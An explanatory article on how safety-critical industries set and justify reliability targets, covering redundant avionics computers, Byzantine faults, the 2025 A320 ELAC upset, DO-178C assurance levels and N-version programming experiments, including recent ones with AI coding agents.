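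Makers of medical devices assign no failure rate to their software. Under IEC 62304 (published in 2006, last amended in 2015), they put it in one of three classes, which determines how much design, testing and documentation they have to do. Software belongs in class A if its failure can't cause injury, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, because engineers have no agreed way to estimate the probability. Protection outside the software can lower the class. For example, infusion pump software that could deliver a fatal overdose belongs in class C, but a separate mechanical limit on the dose might bring it down to B or A.

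### Figures that look alike

The table gives the figure that each industry uses for its most dangerous failures.

| Industry | Figure | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 10^-9 | Per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition on one aircraft |
| Industrial plants, SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Per demand | One safety function that acts on rare demands |
| Industrial plants, SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Per hour | One safety function in frequent or continuous use |
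| Cars, ASIL D | Below 10^-8 | Per operating hour | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal in one car |
| Railways, EU target | 10^-9 | Per operating hour | One function whose failure could directly kill many people |
| Nuclear plants | 10^-4 (existing) or 10^-5 (new) | Per reactor-year | Severe core damage at one reactor from all the causes analysed |
| Nuclear shutdown system, Sizewell B | 10^-4 | Per demand | One protection system |
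| Air traffic control, Advanced Automation System | Three seconds, later five minutes | Outage per year | One key computer |
| Medical software, class C | None | None | One software system |

These figures are not directly comparable, even in the same units. The target for a new reactor, 10^-5 per year, is about 10^-9 per hour, which is numerically the same as the airliner limit. The reactor target covers the whole plant, however, while the airliner limit covers one failure condition out of an assumed hundred. The possible harm also differs, since a core damage accident may kill nobody or force the evacuation of a region.

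Total hours of use matter as much as the hourly limit. At the ASIL D limit, a billion cars each driven 300 hours a year would together violate a given safety goal about 3,000 times a year. The world's airliners fly perhaps 60 million hours a year, so a given catastrophic condition at its limit would occur about once in 17 years.

A fairer comparison would use the same measure of harm, such as one person's chance of dying in a year. If an airliner had a hundred catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would face a risk of 8 × 10^-5. If a car had twenty ASIL D safety goals, all at the limit, and every violation were fatal, someone who drove 300 hours a year would face a risk of 6 × 10^-5. These risks are similar even though the limit for cars is ten times looser. The assumption of twenty goals is arbitrary, but making no assumption would be worse because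 it would treat one safety goal as the whole car.

### A fixed ceiling on risk

All these methods need somebody to decide what risk is tolerable. One approach is to set a ceiling that everyone must stay below, which regulators and engineers have justified in several ways. The Concorde standard started from the existing accident rate. Under a similar principle, a new French railway system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.

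A German principle starts from the natural death rate instead. In rich countries, children between about 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, around 2 × 10^-4 per year. The principle assumes that a person is exposed to at most twenty technical systems, which is as much a guess as the hundred failure conditions assumed for an airliner. It then allows each system a twentieth of the children's death rate, or 10^-5 deaths per person per year.

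Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also uses ceilings. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year is normally unacceptable for workers. The limit is one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The regulator considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable and usually doesn't require further reductions.

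A ceiling gives everyone the same minimum protection, and engineers know when they have finished. But it can force a company to spend a large sum on a tiny gain, or let a company that already meets the target ignore a cheap improvement.

### When is further safety too expensive?

Between those limits, British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. According to the judgment, as quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

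UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft from British pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. A company may reject a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is at least one and rises with the danger. The courts have never said exactly what should determine it, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from figures given to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

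To calculate the benefit, companies need a monetary value for preventing a death. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, stresses that this is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. If 100,000 people would each pay £24 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £2.4 million to prevent one expected death. This is close to the official British figure, which Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives as £2,411,659 per road death, in 2023 prices despite the title. The figure includes lost output and medical costs as well as grief and suffering. The Department for Transport publishes the current value in its regularly updated *TAG data book* (2018).

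The American value is much higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For 2023 it was $13.2 million, more than four times the British figure at that year's exchange rate. American officials rely mainly on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, whereas the British value goes back to surveys in the 1990s. The British test therefore isn't always more demanding, since multiplying the British value by a factor of 3 gives about $9 million per death prevented, still less than the American value without any factor.

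To see how the test affects a reliability target, suppose each burst of the vessel would kill two workers. The table gives the value of the deaths that each tenfold improvement would prevent, and the most that a company would have to spend over 30 years with a factor of 3. It leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits and would lower the totals somewhat.

| Improvement in the average time between bursts | Value of deaths prevented per year | Most the company must spend over 30 years |
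|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 years | £434,000 | £39 million |
| 100 to 1,000 years | £43,400 | £3.9 million |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | £4,340 | £390,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 years | £434 | £39,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million years | £43 | £3,900 |

Each tenfold improvement is worth a tenth as much as the one before, so even if every step cost the same, the company would eventually reach one that wasn't worth paying for. The company's own ceiling of once in 100,000 years requires the fourth improvement at any price, but the cost test requires it only if it costs no more than £39,000, which may not pay for another shutdown system. Damage to the plant could change the result, because HSE subtracts the losses a company avoids from the cost. If a burst would also destroy £50 million of equipment, the fourth improvement would save another £4,500 a year, ten times the value of the lives.

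HSE does not accept this kind of cost-benefit analysis as a company's only argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. If similar plants normally fit a SIL 2 shutdown system, a company will have trouble arguing that it can do without one. According to Ladkin (2008), the regulator uses IEC 61508 as a measure of whether a safety-critical system meets the legal test. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, describes the test as mainly qualitative. Inspectors ask what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. They don't consider whether the operator can afford a measure, but they don't demand best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires.

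In practice, much of the British duty means following the standards, and the cost test matters most for new or unusual hazards. There is also the least data on these hazards, so two competent engineers could reach different answers. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, recently found that train and track companies could assess the costs and benefits of safety measures more consistently.

The UK government thinks that nuclear regulation in particular has become too expensive. In its response to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), it proposed that everyone in the system test whether a decision "adds cost and delay with little meaningful benefit" and not proceed if it does. This test leaves open how far the cost may exceed the benefit before a measure becomes unreasonable.

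## How do redundant computers reach such low failure rates?

Aircraft computers fail far more often than the limit for catastrophic conditions allows. In *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform*, Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues (2021) put the realistic failure rate of avionics hardware at about 10^-5 per hour in one passage and 10^-4 in another. The limit is 10,000 to 100,000 times lower, and no choice of parts will close that gap. Designers therefore use redundancy, fitting several computers, or channels, that can each do the job.

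Suppose an aircraft has two channels, each with a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, and can fly safely on either. On a ten-hour flight:

chance that one particular channel fails = 10^-5 × 10 = 10^-4

chance that both fail = 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8

average rate = 10^-8 ÷ 10 = 10^-9 per hour

On paper, two ordinary computers meet the airliner limit. If they were less reliable and each failed at 10^-4 per hour, the pair would miss the limit, at 10^-7 per hour on a ten-hour flight, but adding a third computer would lower the rate to 10^-10. The hourly rate is higher on longer flights because a second failure has more time to follow the first. For two computers it is λ²t, where λ is each computer's hourly failure rate and t is the flight time in hours, so doubling the flight time doubles the rate.

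### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the channels fail independently. A lightning strike or an overheated equipment bay can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 1% of each channel's failures also disable the other, the aircraft loses both at a rate of 0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit of 10^-9. Meeting that limit requires that no more than one failure in 10,000 be of this kind. A third channel barely helps if the same events disable it too.

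The calculation also assumes that both channels work at take-off. If a backup failure can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours, the backup is out of action 0.5% of the time on average (10^-5 × 1,000 ÷ 2). The main channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, so the aircraft loses both channels at a rate of about 5 × 10^-8 per hour. Testing the backup before every flight restores the original figure if the test finds every fault.

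Finally, the system has to detect that the active channel has failed and switch to a working one. Its coverage is the proportion of failures it catches. If the active channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and coverage is 99%, the system leaves a faulty channel in control at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. Adding more spare channels doesn't lower that rate.

| Assumption about the two channels | Rate of losing control, per hour | Multiple of the 10^-9 limit |
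|---|---|---|
| Independent, tested before each flight, perfect detection | 10^-9 | 1 |
| 1% of failures strike both | About 10^-7 | 100 |
| Backup's failure hidden for up to 1,000 hours | About 5 × 10^-8 | 50 |
| 1% of the active channel's failures go undetected | About 10^-7 | 100 |

Most of the engineering in a redundant system goes into keeping these percentages small. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider it reasonable to treat physical hardware failures as independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation from each other and enough shielding from their surroundings. They don't extend this assumption to design faults.

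### Voting

Two channels that give different answers reveal that something is wrong, but not which channel is at fault. With three, a voter can take the majority. The system then fails only if at least two channels are wrong, and Butler and Finelli give the probability, where p is the chance that any one channel fails:

P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If each channel has a probability p = 10^-4 of failing during the ten-hour flight, the probability that two of the three fail is 3 × 10^-8, or 3 × 10^-9 per hour. This is three times the rate for two channels with perfect detection, because three different pairs can now fail, but the third channel lets the system identify the faulty one. With a fourth channel, the system can outvote a bad channel, remove it and still have three left to vote. The system then fails only after three channels have failed, and the rate falls to about 4 × 10^-13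 per hour, as long as the failures are independent and happen one at a time.

Flight-control channels rarely produce exactly the same number because they read their sensors at slightly different moments. Voters therefore often choose the middle value of three. If one channel is faulty, the middle value still falls within the range of the two good values, so even a wildly wrong command has little effect.

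A single voter would break the no-single-failure rule, because its failure alone could cause a disaster. One solution is to vote in several places at once. Another is to let the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, combine the commands physically. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) analyses a NASA research design that uses this second method. Four computers check one another, and their actuators push on the same surface in parallel. When one computer fails, its command goes to zero and the other three multiply theirs by 4/3, so the total force stays the same. After a second failure the multiplier becomes 2. Backes and colleagues found mistakes in the written requirements when they translated them into logic, so the machinery that manages redundancy can have design faults too.

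### When one fault looks different to different computers

Majority voting works if all the voters receive the same values. Researchers at SRI International learned how important this is in the 1970s, while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an aircraft computer for NASA. SIFT ran each critical task on several processors and compared the results in software. To stay synchronized, each processor had to adjust its clock to the others.

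If three processors each set their clock to the middle of the three readings, one faulty clock can keep the other two from synchronizing. For example, if clock A reads 100 milliseconds and clock B reads 102, a faulty clock C can send 98 to A and 104 to B. A then compares 98, 100 and 102, while B compares 100, 102 and 104. Each clock's own reading is already in the middle, so neither adjusts, and the two good clocks can drift apart until voting fails.

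Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport, all then at SRI, proved in 1980 that no method could solve the general problem of reaching agreement among three units if one of them may send conflicting messages. In 1982 they restated it as the Byzantine generals problem. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal ones must agree on whether to attack, even though a traitor may tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". Engineers now call a unit's conflicting messages a Byzantine fault.

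Four units, such as a sensor and three computers, can tolerate one Byzantine fault. Suppose a faulty sensor sends an angle of 5 degrees to two computers and 15 degrees to the third. Each computer passes on what it received, so all three end up with the readings 5, 5 and 15 and choose 5. If the sensor works but one computer passes on false readings, the other two still have a majority for the true value. With only two computers, one might receive 5 from the sensor and a report of 15 from the other computer, and it couldn't tell which was faulty. In general, tolerating m such faults takes at least 3m + 1 units and m + 1 rounds of messages, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty unit can't forge.

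Ordinary hardware defects can cause these faults. A worn transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. In May 2008, the four main computers of the space shuttle Discovery disagreed while the shuttle was on the ground. Engineers found that the computers were sound and traced the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all of them.

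Byzantine faults are uncommon, but even rare faults can break a limit of 10^-9 per hour. If one failure in a thousand were Byzantine, three channels that each fail at 10^-5 per hour would together produce Byzantine faults at 3 × 10^-8 per hour. A design that could not survive one would fail thirty times as often as the limit allows.

### Boeing's 777: nine processors and a middle value

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, relies mainly on voting. It is fly-by-wire, meaning computers and electrical signals carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. It has three primary flight computers, each containing three lanes with processors of different makes. Three data buses connect the computers to four units that drive the actuators. Each computer receives data from all three buses but transmits on only one, so a computer that sends nonsense can block only its own bus.

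In normal flight, one lane in each computer calculates commands while the others check it. The three computers exchange their results, and each selects the middle value to send to the actuator units. Suppose the active lane in the left computer develops a fault and calculates a steep nose-down command, while the centre and right computers calculate a slight nose-up one. The steep command is never the middle value, so it doesn't reach the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down. The left computer's other lanes detect the error and shut out the faulty lane, and one of them takes over, so the aircraft still has three working computers. If a second lane fails in the left computer, that computer stops transmitting and the aircraft continues on two.

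If all three computers failed, the actuator units could pass the pilots' commands straight to the control surfaces. Cables to the horizontal stabiliser and one pair of spoilers (panels on top of the wings) provide a last mechanical backup.

Redundancy can also keep a failed part in service long enough for a design fault to make it dangerous. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up without command and slowed until its stall warning activated. Australian investigators found that one accelerometer in a fault-tolerant sensor unit had failed in 2001, and the unit had kept working without it, as designed. When a second accelerometer failed four years later, a software error allowed the unit to use readings from the first one again. The crew regained control and nobody was hurt.

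### Airbus's A320: computers that switch themselves off

Airbus took a different approach with the A320, which entered service in 1988. Five main computers control its surfaces: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes each computer as a self-checking pair, in which a command channel drives the surfaces and a monitoring channel checks it. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results differ too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself without having to identify which channel was wrong.

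Pairing two channels in each computer makes false commands rare but shutdowns more frequent. If each channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the computer shuts down at about 2 × 10^-5 per hour, because either channel's failure stops it. The aircraft therefore needs several of these computers, though it can fly safely on one.

ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators. If a memory fault made its command channel order the nose down, the sequence would go roughly like this:

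1. The monitoring channel calculates a different command. It also compares the elevator's actual position with the position it expects.
2. If the difference exceeds a set threshold and persists, relays cut ELAC 2 off from the actuators. The signal that marks it as healthy stops.
3. ELAC 1, which has been running all along, takes over almost instantly through the second actuator on each elevator.
4. If ELAC 1 fails too, a SEC takes over with simpler control laws, the rules that convert a movement of the stick into a movement of the surfaces.
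5. If no computer is left, the pilots can still steer through mechanical links to the horizontal stabiliser and the rudder.

If the threshold is too tight, small, normal differences between healthy sensors will shut down good computers, but if it is too loose, a false command can move the aircraft before the computer disconnects. Briere and colleagues describe how Airbus assesses what errors below the threshold do to the aircraft's handling and structure. The monitoring channel can also fail silently, so the computers test themselves whenever the aircraft is powered up, at least once a day.

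Four of the five computers can move the elevators. If they failed independently, the chance of losing all four on a ten-hour flight would be (2 × 10^-4)^4, or about 1.6 × 10^-15. That figure is not credible, because something would probably disable several computers together long before four separate faults coincided. Airbus designed the layout around this danger. The computers sit in three different places, in case a disintegrating engine destroys part of the aircraft. Some cables run under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. Two electrical networks with no point in common normally supply the power, and any one of three hydraulic circuits is enough to control the aircraft.

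The ELACs and SECs also came from different teams, which used different processors and wrote their software separately. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes an A320 flight on which both ELACs failed after the air conditioning broke down and the temperature rose. The paper traces the failures to a component in one batch of the computers. Any number of extra ELACs from that batch might have failed in the same heat, but the SECs contained different parts. Such differences are getting harder to maintain because there are fewer suppliers of electronic components, so two teams choosing separately may pick the same part. Airbus now has the teams agree in advance to choose different parts.

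Some of the redundancy is for the airline's convenience. On the A340-600, a later and larger Airbus, four computers can control pitch, although Traverse and colleagues say that three would meet the safety objectives. The fourth lets the aircraft take off with one computer out of order.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

The JetBlue A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025 had this protection. According to the investigators' account in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), it was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost only about 100 feet. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report to the FAA, which identified ELAC 2 as the cause. BEA said the upset likely happened during a switchover between ELACs.

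On 28 November, Airbus told operators that the software vulnerable to radiation was standard L104, fitted to the ELAC B version of the computer. In the worst case, the elevators might move far enough to overstress the airframe. The FAA listed the possible consequence as loss of continued safe flight and landing, which would make it a catastrophic condition.

European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace the affected computers or return them to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) describes operators rushing to do this over a weekend. When Flying published *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft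 still needed the work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need it, at three hours of labour, or $255, each. The cost estimate leaves out parts and cancelled flights.

A bit flip in one channel is the sort of random fault that redundancy handles best. In a system with three voting channels, the other two would outvote it, and in a self-checking pair the monitoring channel should catch it. According to Daniels, airliners typically also have memory that corrects its own errors, though this doesn't protect data inside the processor. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, he and his colleagues also kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with its 0s and 1s swapped. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 lacked both a cross-check and enough protection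 of this kind.

If he is right, the weak point was coverage, because a false command reached the elevators before the faulty computer was removed from control. Both ELACs on an aircraft would have had the same vulnerability, but a single particle would strike only one, leaving the other available. Adding a third ELAC with the same software would not have stopped the false command from reaching the elevators.

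One event is a weak basis for estimating a failure rate. If all 6,000 aircraft had flown nine hours a day with L104 for a full year, they would have logged about 20 million hours, and one upset in that time would imply a rate of about 5 × 10^-8 per hour. The release was recent, so the actual total was probably lower and the rate higher. But this upset was far from catastrophic, and nobody knows what fraction of such events would be severe enough to break an aircraft. The same fleet would need about 50 years to fly a billion hours, so the absence of a crash could not have shown that the software met the limit.

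Responsibility for the fault is also unsettled. Thales makes the ELAC, but a post in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* quotes the company as telling Reuters that it is not responsible for the software behind the function concerned. American investigators had the computers examined at a Thales plant in France. In a preliminary report published on 29 January 2026, they noted Airbus's concern that the software design may have contributed, but they did not establish a cause.

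In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install approved later versions as well as L103+. The agency still described the ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor, and its explanation of the event did not mention radiation.

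## How are the targets applied to software?

Extra channels give little protection against a design fault, because three flight computers running the same program may all produce the same wrong answer. Butler and Finelli argue that in one sense software has no reliability, because it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

Any randomness comes from the inputs. A flight-control program typically runs 10 to 100 times a second on fresh sensor readings. If each input has the same small chance p of triggering a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, then

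P(failure by time t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

This is the same formula as for hardware, with a failure rate of Kp. At ten inputs a second, a rate of 10^-9 per hour allows one failure in 36 trillion inputs. Rushby estimates that engineers can feasibly measure failure rates only down to about 10^-4 by random testing, so nobody can check directly that a program meets the airliner limit.

### A level instead of a rate

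Aviation regulators therefore set a development assurance level for software rather than a failure rate. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the software. The levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart issued as ED-12C. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), accepts the standard as one way to comply with the rules. A manufacturer may propose another method if it is equally safe, but a manufacturer that uses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for its software's level.

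An objective is something the manufacturer has to demonstrate, for example, that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The safety assessment sets the software's level according to the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to. The table uses the counts in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

| Level | Severity class | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
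|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 71 | The strictest test coverage, more independent checks |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 69 | Independent checks, decision coverage |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 62 | Checks on the design and source code, statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 26 | Checks on the main requirements and the finished program |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | None |

Published counts for level D differ, partly because the previous version, DO-178B, had 28 objectives at that level. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C for NASA and the FAA, also has 26 level D objectives.

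At level D, the manufacturer must show that the software's high-level requirements match what the aircraft needs, and that the finished program meets them, even when it receives abnormal inputs. It must also plan the work and track every version, but nobody has to examine the detailed requirements, the architecture or the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, most of which cover these intermediate steps.

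Level B adds only seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether engineers can verify the requirements and code, and one concerns test coverage. The larger change is that someone else, or a suitable tool, must perform twelve checks that programmers could perform on their own work at level C. Level A adds two objectives, one on test coverage and one on machine code that doesn't correspond to anything in the source code, and requires more of the checks to be done independently.

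All this work compares the software with its requirements, which come from outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that following the standard may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Software like the Mars Polar Lander's, which did what its programmers had been told to make it do, could satisfy many of the objectives and still crash the vehicle. The standard also relies on engineers choosing the right severity class. If they class a potentially catastrophic failure as minor, the software has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71.

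### How much of the program have the tests exercised?

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. This measure, structural coverage, gets stricter from level C to level A. Suppose a program raises the spoilers on the wings to destroy lift after landing, according to this rule:

deploy if armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)

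The rule as a whole is a decision, and each of its three parts is a condition that can be true or false.

Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement at least once. One normal landing, with all three conditions true, is enough to run the statement that raises the spoilers.

Level B requires decision coverage, so the tests have to make the rule come out true at least once and false at least once. Adding a landing on which the pilots haven't armed the spoilers provides the false result. But both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed AND instead of OR. An aircraft skidding along a flooded runway, with its weight on the wheels but the wheels not yet spinning, would then get no spoilers.

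Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |

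Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning. The program with the mistaken AND fails tests 1 and 4.

Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2^n tests, while MC/DC often needs only n + 1. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. But the smaller set can miss mistakes. If the programmer had written the rule so that exactly one of the two wheel signals had to be true, all four tests would pass with full coverage, yet the spoilers would stay down on every normal landing. A test written from the requirements would almost certainly catch that mistake, but might miss one that affected a rarer combination. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If the programmer forgot to include the spinning-wheels condition, three tests would fully cover the remaining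 two.

### Writing the program several times

Another approach, called N-version programming, copies what works for hardware. Several teams write the same program separately, the computers run all the versions, and a voter takes the majority result. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each failed on one input in a million, and failed independently, the majority result would be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. At one run per second, the failure rate would drop from 3.6 × 10^-3 per hour for one program to about 10^-8 per hour for the three together.

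Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

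Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Several others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, handled only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

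Voting still made failures roughly 17 times less frequent. Knight and Leveson later reported that a single program failed on average on 7 cases in 10,000, and a group of three on about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that a group of three would have failed on about one case in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

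### The objections

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said the result reflected a casual classroom process, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the common mistakes. The critics thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few, but the students had tested their programs before those tests. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson also found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind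 shared failures.

The critics also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that experiment didn't test whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment tested this with 20 programs from four universities, and its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

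A further objection was that the system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error. If they all disagree, the voter can detect the fault. That is useful on a railway. A system in Gothenburg, Sweden, for example, turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Detecting a fault is much less useful in an aircraft that needs an answer to stay in the air.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Their result shows that engineers can't take independence for granted, but not how strongly the failures of larger programs are related.

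AI has since made extra versions cheap to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The other groups failed on an average of about 416 cases, close to the maximum of 419. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one error shared by many programs, which drew the wrong circle around three points.

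*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 AI models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

### Why separately written programs fail together

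Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave an explanation in 1985 that doesn't require the programmers to share any training or habits. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

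The probability that two programs fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, that variance is above zero, and the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, even if teams on different continents wrote the programs.

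Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that two teams' programs could fail together less often than if they failed independently, provided the teams use methods so different that inputs which are hard for one are easy for the other. Airbus used separate teams and processors for the ELACs and SECs to try to gain some of this benefit. But the engineers would need to know how much the difficult inputs overlap, and Butler and Finelli argue that measuring this for extremely reliable systems takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

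### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

Given these results, software assurance depends mostly on DO-178C's levels, and critics object that nobody has connected those levels to the failure rates in the table. Software that can contribute to a major condition, limited to 10^-5 per hour, needs level C. The limit for a hazardous condition is a hundred times stricter, but the level it requires, B, adds only seven objectives and more independence. Rushby asks how a few extra objectives could reduce the failure rate so much, and how MC/DC could reduce it by another factor of 100. He finds MC/DC especially puzzling because it selects tests to exercise the code's logic, whereas measuring a failure rate requires inputs as they occur in service.

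Holloway and Graydon found that the standard seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and least on why each was assigned to a particular level.

Comparing the failure records of level A and level B software wouldn't easily settle the matter, because there should be almost nothing to count at either level. Rushby and colleagues point out that developers of such software expect to have removed the faults before the final checks, and expect no failures in service.

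### Software that may have no serious faults

Littlewood proposed a different way to interpret the levels, which he and Rushby developed. More checking may make people more confident that a program contains no fault capable of causing a serious failure, rather than reduce its failure rate from once in 10^7 hours to once in 10^9. Rushby calls such software "possibly perfect", though it can still have harmless bugs.

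Let p be the probability that the software has no such fault, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. Then Rushby and colleagues give:

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If p is 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing seriously, however long the fleet flies. An engineer relying on a failure rate alone would need to show a rate of about 10^-10 per flight to promise the same 99% chance over 100 million flights.

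This links level A to 10^-9. In Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, a failure condition at the airliner limit has about a 1% chance of occurring over the fleet's life. Being 99% sure that the software can't cause it gives the same protection. Examining requirements and code might plausibly justify 99% confidence, but it could never justify a claim to have observed one failure in a billion hours.

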